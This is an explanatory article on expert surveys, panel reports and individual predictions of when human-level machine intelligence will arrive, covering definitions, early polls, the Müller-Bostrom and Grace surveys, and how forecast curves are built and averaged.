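# Expert surveys, panel reports and singularist predictions about human-level machine intelligence

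## What human-level machine intelligence means and who predicts it

Human-level machine intelligence loosely means artificial intelligence (AI) that can do what people can do, either across all human work or across everything people do with their minds. There is no agreed test for it. Even so, AI researchers have answered polls about its arrival since the early 1970s, expert committees have written relevant reports, and inventors, authors and company heads have publicly predicted specific years for it.

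In 2016 these sources gave very different answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by seventeen experts as the first report of Stanford University's long-running One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, and their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, had predicted since the 1990s that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

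That disagreement is partly real, since the Stanford panel looked ahead to 2030, a year past Kurzweil's date, and expected useful but specialised tools. But it also comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. The panel gave no probabilities, Kurzweil named a single year, and the researchers' answers form a probability curve that gives 2029 a modest but real chance. All three also had different machines in mind.

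### The main terms

The largest surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) told respondents that HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that reads X-rays better than any radiologist but costs ten times as much would not qualify. The researchers asked respondents to set aside work where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore arrives when someone could build the machines, even if no employer buys them.

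Other groups use the term HLMI for easier targets. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, it meant machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists this definition beside seven others. The forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, but there the term covers only cognitive tasks.

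Full automation of labor (FAOL) is similar to HLMI but is defined by occupation, as the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since a job is roughly a bundle of tasks, one would expect the two to arrive close together. Respondents in 2023 put them about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. Both questions carried the same instruction to think about feasibility, so Sarma and colleagues are mistaken when they offer the explanation that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have made the same mistake, a possibility that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise in the preprint of the survey paper.

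Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that rival the human brain and can be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001.

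Definitions have multiplied since. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that wages, regulation and institutions decide which work counts as valuable, so the threshold depends on society as much as on the machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires AGI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's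 "Levels of AGI" grades performance, generality and autonomy separately, with performance running from "emerging" to "superhuman", and sets no single threshold for AGI.

AGI has so many definitions that people can disagree about whether it already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he doubted there would ever be a single test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had already declared AGI in 2023, arguing that language models could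 do things nobody had directly trained them to do. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts this view with that of Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Musser finds that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. This confuses how general a system is with how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models could attempt almost anything, but did most of it badly.

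The singularity is a predicted period in which machines improve themselves so fast that human life changes in ways no one can forecast. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion", and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" with an essay in 1993. The argument is that AI systems will come to do nearly all research and development, including research on AI, and that each improved system will then do the next round of research faster. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers about a version of the argument in which this loop speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years.

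### An AI that can do every desk job and no plumbing

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do any computer-based job better and more cheaply than the people who do it now. It drafts contracts, runs payrolls, writes software and plans advertising campaigns. But it can't replace a pipe under a kitchen sink, because it has no body and no robot exists that it could control to do the work.

| Definition | Does this AI meet it? | Why |
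|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | No | Replacing a pipe is a task, and the definition covers every task |
| FAOL | No | Plumbing is an occupation |
| HLMI, AI Futures Project | Very likely | Only cognitive tasks count |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably | They leave out motor skills and touch on purpose, but the AI must still pass all ten sets of mental tests |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Unclear | The answer turns on how much valuable work happens at a desk |
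| Superintelligence | Not on this description | Beating ordinary office workers is a lower bar than greatly exceeding the best experts in nearly every field |

The machine would also qualify under "Levels of AGI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that physical abilities make a system more general under that scheme, but a system can count as general without them.

In 2023 the survey respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment website from scratch within five years, but to need 17 years before it could wire a new house. A forecaster could therefore plausibly expect AI that can do office work in 2030 and competent robot plumbers in 2055. That forecaster should answer "2030" to some of these definitions and "2055" to others. Readers could mistake the two answers for a change of mind, or for a 25-year disagreement between two people.

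Forecasters who agree on what the machine is may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major effect on jobs before 2045" could both be right.

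### Who counts as a singularist

A singularist is someone who publicly predicts that human-level AI will come soon and lead quickly to runaway progress. The older word "singularitarian", which Kurzweil applied to himself in 2005, often suggests a person who looks forward to the event. "Singularist" is neutral about whether the prediction is foolish and whether the person making it is pleased.

The prediction has two parts, that HLMI will arrive early and that far more capable machines will quickly follow, and many people accept one without the other. AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that HLMI existed and to say how soon machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. A researcher with those views could expect HLMI in 2029 and still not expect an intelligence explosion.

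Some people who give early dates reject the usual labels. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In the same essay he dismissed the idea of a world transformed within days, which he linked to the word "Singularity". Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told a podcast in 2026 that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", and also that it was "close, at least".

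The date someone predicts for HLMI also does not show whether they are optimistic about it. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 in which AI progress runs away within a few years, has two endings, and in one of them AI systems wipe out humanity. Surveys ask about timing and value in separate questions. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

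### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of an uncertain date is a curve. Along the bottom run the years, and the height of the curve at any year is the probability that the event will have happened by then. In symbols, if T is the unknown year of arrival, the curve is

F(y) = P(T ≤ y),

the probability that T is no later than year y. The curve can rise or stay level but can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. The chance of arrival between two years is the difference between their heights. The curve need not reach 100% either, since a forecaster may think the event could never happen.

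The 50% year is the year in which the curve reaches F(y) = 0.5. If that year is 2047, the forecaster thinks arrival by 2047 is as likely as not. Newspapers tend to report this as "experts predict AI by 2047", which leaves out the other half of the probability, that AI arrives later or never.

Surveys build such curves from very few numbers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points and averaged all the curves into a single probability curve, called an aggregate forecast.

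The 2023 aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The cumulative probability cannot fall over time, so the chance of HLMI by 2029 must be at least 10%. A straight line between the two points puts it at about 14%. A researcher whose 50% year is 2047 can therefore still think Kurzweil's date of 2029 is possible, and HLMI arriving in 2029 would not by itself prove the survey wrong. Even the 2016 survey, whose 50% year was 2061, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues.

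Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", a condition that summaries of the curve usually omit. If there is a serious chance of a large war or a long ban on AI research, the curve without that condition would be somewhat lower.

Averaging forecasts also mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and the 50% year of the average may be a date that few of them had in mind. If one researcher is certain that HLMI will come in the early 2030s and another is certain that it will come after 2080, their average curve climbs to 50% in the 2030s and then stays flat for almost half a century. A very slight drop in the first researcher's certainty would move the 50% year from the 2030s to the 2080s. Real surveys have hundreds of respondents and much smoother curves, but the same problem applies to them.

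A year given by one person needs even more care, because the person may not say whether it is a 50% year, a best guess, a deadline or the date of a story. The year in the title of *AI 2027*, for example, is the scenario's date. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a 50% year for AGI of about 2031 when he discussed his timelines publicly, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

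### The kinds of evidence

Surveys put the same questions to many researchers, most of whom have studied AI but not forecasting. In a panel report, a small group of experts agrees on a text, usually about a question someone else has set, and seldom gives probabilities. Individual predictions come from one author or company head, who chooses the date and the definition and often gives the fullest argument. Forecasting panels repeatedly ask a fixed group narrower questions, sometimes including superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, alongside the specialists. Interviews reach fewer people but draw out the reasons for their predicted dates.

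Scored records compare old forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of HLMI itself cannot be scored yet, so these records cover smaller events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on one panel expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's batch of those problems soon after the survey closed. Experts do not always guess too low. The forecasters whom the AI Futures Project polled on what would happen in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care.

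## Small polls of researchers, 1973 to 2013

Polls about human-level AI were small until 2016. The five described here reached between 21 and 170 people each, and three of them took place at a single conference. In the three from 2009 onwards, respondents gave probabilities, and the median year by which they saw a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050 each time. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since individual answers differed by decades or even centuries, some people thought such AI would never be built, and many respondents had gone to the conference because they already took the idea seriously.

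### Two early polls

The earliest known poll appeared in *Nature*. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) includes a graph of answers that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence had given the year before. They estimated how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) takes the split from a clearer table of the same data: 27% expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62 and are probably head counts.

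Michie's respondents apparently had only five options, so someone who meant 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that the answers seem inconsistent with the popular story that early AI researchers always thought success was twenty years away. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, and most later polls gave a shorter wait of thirty to forty years. The popular story is based largely on public statements, which tend to be more optimistic. Michie's respondents also far outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection Grace checked.

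Michie does not explain how the 67 respondents were chosen, and nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. He offered their answers only as "samples of subjective opinion", because he saw no objective basis for a forecast. Some also answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

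Muehlhauser knows of no other expert poll on the arrival date until 2005. In 2006, Dartmouth College held the conference AI@50, fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. The organisers put multiple-choice questions to the audience. They never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who print a selection. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 chose more than fifty years and 50 never. The other 23 thought it could happen by 2056.

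No later poll drew answers nearly as sceptical, though the wording may partly explain this. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" could include a sense of humour, which a machine wouldn't need for most jobs. On the same day, the audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 voters, 49% chose fifty years or less, compared with only 19% for the similar-sounding first question.

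The audience was unusual too. It included every living participant in the 1956 workshop, graduate students with US military research funding, and a few theorists. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the voters as a handpicked group of academics who mostly did not work on AGI.

### Polls at two specialist conferences

People who did work on AGI gave much earlier dates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build general intelligence. The survey used several milestones instead of a single definition of human-level AI. The median 50% year was 2030 for matching a third-grade pupil, 2040 for passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality science. The median 10% year was 2020 for all three.

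The respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. One argued that Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes for human also has to imitate human irrationality and error. Another thought a machine with better language processing might pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. They also disagreed about the danger. Four of the 21 thought there was a more than 60% chance that the first AI to pass the Turing test would turn out badly for humanity, whoever built it.

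Six respondents to the AGI-09 survey were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney, though all but four said they did AI research. Nobody recorded how many people declined to take part. AI Impacts, on its *AGI-09 Survey* page, calls the respondents experts in the field but "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a January 2011 poll of another conference, the Winter Intelligence meeting of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The poll collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine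 by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

Sandberg and Bostrom also published the spread of answers. The middle half of the years given for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, with the earliest at 2030 and the latest at 3050. One respondent gave the year 10,000 for a 90% chance. Two of the 35 respondents thought such a machine impossible, and three more implied that the chance of its ever arriving was between 50% and 90%.

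The same people estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. Their median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. One result is little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill, but it is odd that people who were only modestly confident about an event a month away also gave dates for one four decades away.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise "merely an informal polling of an already self-selected group". The group also overlapped significantly with the one polled at AGI-09, according to Müller and Bostrom, so the two polls are not independent samples.

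### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wanted a broader sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups:

- **PT-AI:** participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- **AGI:** participants in two linked conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work, and they were committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence.
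- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the hundred most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

HLMI here had its looser meaning, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they thought "human-level" would put some respondents off and "AGI" or "singularity" would tie the survey to a particular camp. They later wished they had explained "most". A machine might do more than half of the professions on an official list and still be unable to clean, drive or serve food, which are jobs a great many people have.

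Respondents gave the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely if science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Then, assuming HLMI existed, they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next two years and within the next thirty. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

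| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

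The years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, while the last column adds up mean probabilities.

Later writers usually quote the overall 50% year of 2040, which is also the median answer of the AGI group, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, and the simple average of all four is 2047. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives the range 2040 to 2050, which describes the answers better than 2040 alone.

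The mean 50% year was much later, at 2081, because answers could not be earlier than 2012 but could be centuries away. The mean excludes answers of "never", which seven people (4%) ticked for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. Those 28 meant that they would never be 90% sure of HLMI, and not all of them were saying it is impossible. Doubters seem more numerous on another question, which asked which research approaches were most likely to contribute to HLMI. There, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two people ticked "never" for the 10% year, so most of those 30 must have given a date for HLMI while also saying that no method would help to bring it about. Perhaps they misread the option.

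The groups differed more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. Both groups thought a sudden jump unlikely. The median chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 15% in the AGI group and 5% among the most cited authors. Within thirty years, the medians were 90% and 50%. Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This describes the AGI group well, but the most cited authors thought it only as likely as not.

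Their summary also puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, though the two more technical groups, EETN and TOP100, put it at about one in five. The groups differed most on existential catastrophe, to which the AGI group gave 24% and the most cited authors (TOP100) gave 8%. Every group still thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

### Why the venue matters

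Someone who thinks general intelligence is a century away has little reason to attend a conference about building it, so a poll taken there mostly misses that opinion. The Oxford group held some views that were rare elsewhere. For example, 46% of them thought that whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in software, could contribute most to HLMI, while none of the most cited authors did.

Most of the people at Thessaloniki, a philosophy-of-AI meeting, did not do technical work, so their dates could not show what the field's engineers expected. The fiercest critics may also not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had attacked the claims of AI researchers since the 1960s, gave a keynote lecture there and told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If others like him did not reply, that would help explain why a group with a sceptical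 reputation gave a 50% year of 2048, slightly earlier than the most cited authors did.

Combining the groups does not cancel these biases, because the overall figures depend on how many people from each group replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so both conference groups knew whom they were answering, and both replied at much higher rates than the other two. Müller and Bostrom also wrote in the invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted some people and put off others.

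Müller and Bostrom knew about the problem. They had deliberately picked groups with different intellectual backgrounds, and they published the raw data. They also tested whether the people who had not responded were more sceptical. They chose 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer, which three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the one from PT-AI gave a 50% year that was 55 years later than that group's. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had "found no support for the worry" that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. This defence is weak because 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and theirs were the views in question. Their stronger defence is that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of people in the field, not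 to produce a well-founded prediction.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) suspected that the AGI group had skewed Müller and Bostrom's results toward earlier dates. In early 2017 he asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts about HLMI, using the same definition. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts. He also asked 548 readers of a news website, whose median was 2039, almost the same as the 2040 given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

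The comparison only partly supports Walsh's suspicion. The most cited authors in the earlier survey had no special attachment to AGI and still gave 2050, so the AGI group could account for about half of the 21 years between 2040 and 2061. The rest might come from chance, since only 29 of those authors replied, or from the different questionnaire. Walsh offered a short list of dates instead of a free choice of year, and his respondents had just classified 70 occupations by their risk of automation, which may have made them think about difficult jobs.

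## Large surveys of published AI researchers since 2016

Surveying everyone who has recently published ordinary AI research, whether or not they care about human-level machines, is one way to avoid the bias of a specialist conference. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four surveys this way, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. The results of the first three are public. They use HLMI in its strict sense of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

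These surveys had far more respondents than any earlier poll, and invitations were sent according to a rule that anyone can check. But in every wave, at least about four in five invitees did not take part, and the single date that newspapers print depends on a method of combining answers that few readers have seen.

### Invitations and questions

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. For the 2022 survey they contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the 2021 conferences, because another team was surveying the other half. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

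The 2023 survey was much larger. It went to everyone with a findable email address who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences or one journal. Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents got $50, or a gift card or donation of the same value, for a questionnaire that typically took 16 minutes. The researchers first offered the money to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone.

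Each participant received a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short while covering many topics. In 2023, the survey collected 1,714 usable sets of answers about HLMI and 774 about the full automation of labor (FAOL). Each participant also received four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could reach the American Top 40, so each task drew about 250 estimates. Participants were randomly assigned to give either probabilities for set years (fixed-years questions) or years for set probabilities (fixed-probabilities questions) throughout.

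### What the three waves found

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Sets of answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Sets of answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

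Two of these dates have more than one published value. Grace and colleagues give both 2136 and 2138 for the 2016 FAOL result. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI result as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, mostly because six years had passed. In the fourteen months between the second survey and the third, the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier. During those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and governments began to debate how to regulate AI.

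The larger pool of 2023 does not explain the jump, because people who had published at the two original conferences gave a date for a 50% chance that was within about three months of everyone else's. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the people who had answered fixed-probabilities questions in each year, using an average that leaves out the most extreme answers. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years (confidence interval roughly 8 to 17), and the wait for a 50% chance of FAOL had fallen by about 38 years (13 to 62).

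Forecasts for the narrower tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, 21 were given earlier dates and 11 later ones, and the average change was one year. Most of them were already less than ten years off, so they had less room to move. Of 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, even though the date for HLMI, which would include all of them, was earlier.

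Researchers came to expect HLMI more than a decade sooner, but their opinions about what would follow it hardly changed. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion an "even chance". The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty, the same as in 2016.

Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran another large survey in 2019, between the first two waves, and published the timing results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They invited 2,652 researchers, and 524 took part. They also recontacted people who had answered in 2016. The new respondents' 50% year was 2060, in line with the surveys before and after it. Among the people recontacted, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few of them answered again that the change could easily be due to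 chance.

Surveying the same people again is the better design, because a difference between two groups of respondents may only reflect who answered. But the 2019 questions differed from the earlier ones. The definition of human-level machine intelligence allowed for "almost every" task as well as every task, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data is "not directly comparable" with its own. The 2019 survey is decent evidence that opinion changed little in the late 2010s, but poor evidence about whether forecasts moved a few years in either direction.

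### How hundreds of answers become one date

The year 2047 comes out of a calculation with three steps.

The first step turns each person's three answers into a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI as 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one respondent gave exactly those answers, they would make three points on a graph, and a computer would find the gamma distribution that passes closest to them. Gamma distributions are a family of curves often used for waiting times, and two adjustable numbers set the length and shape of each one. The curve can therefore pass exactly through two of the points, but it will usually miss the third by a little.

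In the second step, the researchers average the curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 10%, 30% and 80% in 2040, the aggregate forecast for 2040 is 40%. The last step is to find the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

An example with two people shows how differently this behaves from averaging their dates. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance within 100. Give each an exponential curve, the simplest member of the gamma family, in which the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 10 years for Ana and every 100 years for Ben. After t years the probabilities that it has arrived are

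Ana: 1 − 2^(−t/10)

Ben: 1 − 2^(−t/100)

The average of the two equals one half when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1,

which happens at t ≈ 26. By then Ana's curve has climbed to about 84% and Ben's to about 16%. The mean of their two answers is 55 years, more than twice as long. The average curve crosses 50% early because Ana's curve has done most of its rising before Ben's has properly started.

The same curve reaches 10% after about 3 years and 90% only after about 232. Ana supplies most of the early probability and Ben nearly all of the late probability. Similarly, a minority who expect HLMI very soon can make a real aggregate forecast reach 10% earlier. This effect was small in the 2023 survey. The aggregate forecast reached 10% in 2027, while the median respondent's forecast reached it in 2028 or 2033, depending on the type of question.

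A good reason to average probabilities instead of years is that a few people who answer "never" can distort the mean number of years. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. In 2023 the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which reflects nobody's opinion. Four "never" answers among the 875 people who got fixed-probabilities questions would be enough to produce that mean.

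Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because the result depends little on how strongly skeptics doubt. If one researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by some year and another gives it 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second estimate were 0.1% instead, the average would fall only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to such differences, but Adamczewski could not apply it directly because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can outweigh all the others.

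Adamczewski also found that more than 15% of the individual gamma curves fitted badly. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. The aggregate forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

Adamczewski's decision to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers mattered much more. He thinks the two are close enough in meaning to be versions of one question, so he gave each equal weight. He also used the median of the curves instead of the mean. The result was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. He also pooled the answers because papers citing the survey tended to leave out the FAOL date, 2116. Of seven academic papers he found that quoted a date from the 2023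 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Whether pooling is right depends on why people answer the two questions so differently, which nobody has established. Readers who think the FAOL answers are muddled should prefer 2047, while those who think naming actual jobs made people more realistic should lean towards 2116. For readers with no view, 2073 is a fair summary.

A single forecast year also doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. In Adamczewski's pooled data, the middle half of estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much respondents agreed. The researchers may not realise how divided they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much"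 and only 10% said "a lot".

### Region, seniority and the general public

The sharpest difference between groups in 2016 was geographical. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74. A similar gap appeared in 2022 and 2023, though by 2023 it looked smaller. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The two comparisons are not quite alike, because the first leaves out Europe, where respondents may have been closer to the Asian view. Still, the two groups in 2016 published at the same conferences and read the same papers, so something other than technical knowledge must have contributed to the gap.

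Seniority seems to matter less. In the 2023 survey, neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the predicted dates. That is a weak test, though, because Grace and colleagues split the respondents with such data into quarters of only 36 to 65 people, and a difference of several years could go undetected in groups that small.

People outside the field have tended to expect HLMI sooner than those inside it. In Walsh's 2017 survey, news readers' median forecast was 2039, compared with 2061 for AI researchers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026.

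Part of that gap comes from the question, because the American respondents read a definition that is easier to meet than the strict definition of HLMI. It required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Walsh's comparison is cleaner because both of his groups answered the same question, but his readers had chosen to click on an article about AI. Between 2016 and 2023 the published researchers' forecasts moved fourteen years towards the public's, so if expertise makes people cautious, that caution was not very stable.

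### The people who did not reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. In 2023, 85% of the invited researchers did not take part, so the error could be large even though a low response rate is normal for a survey of this size. The median response rate was 26% in one analysis of 199 surveys, and about 10% would be usual for an invitation list of more than 20,000.

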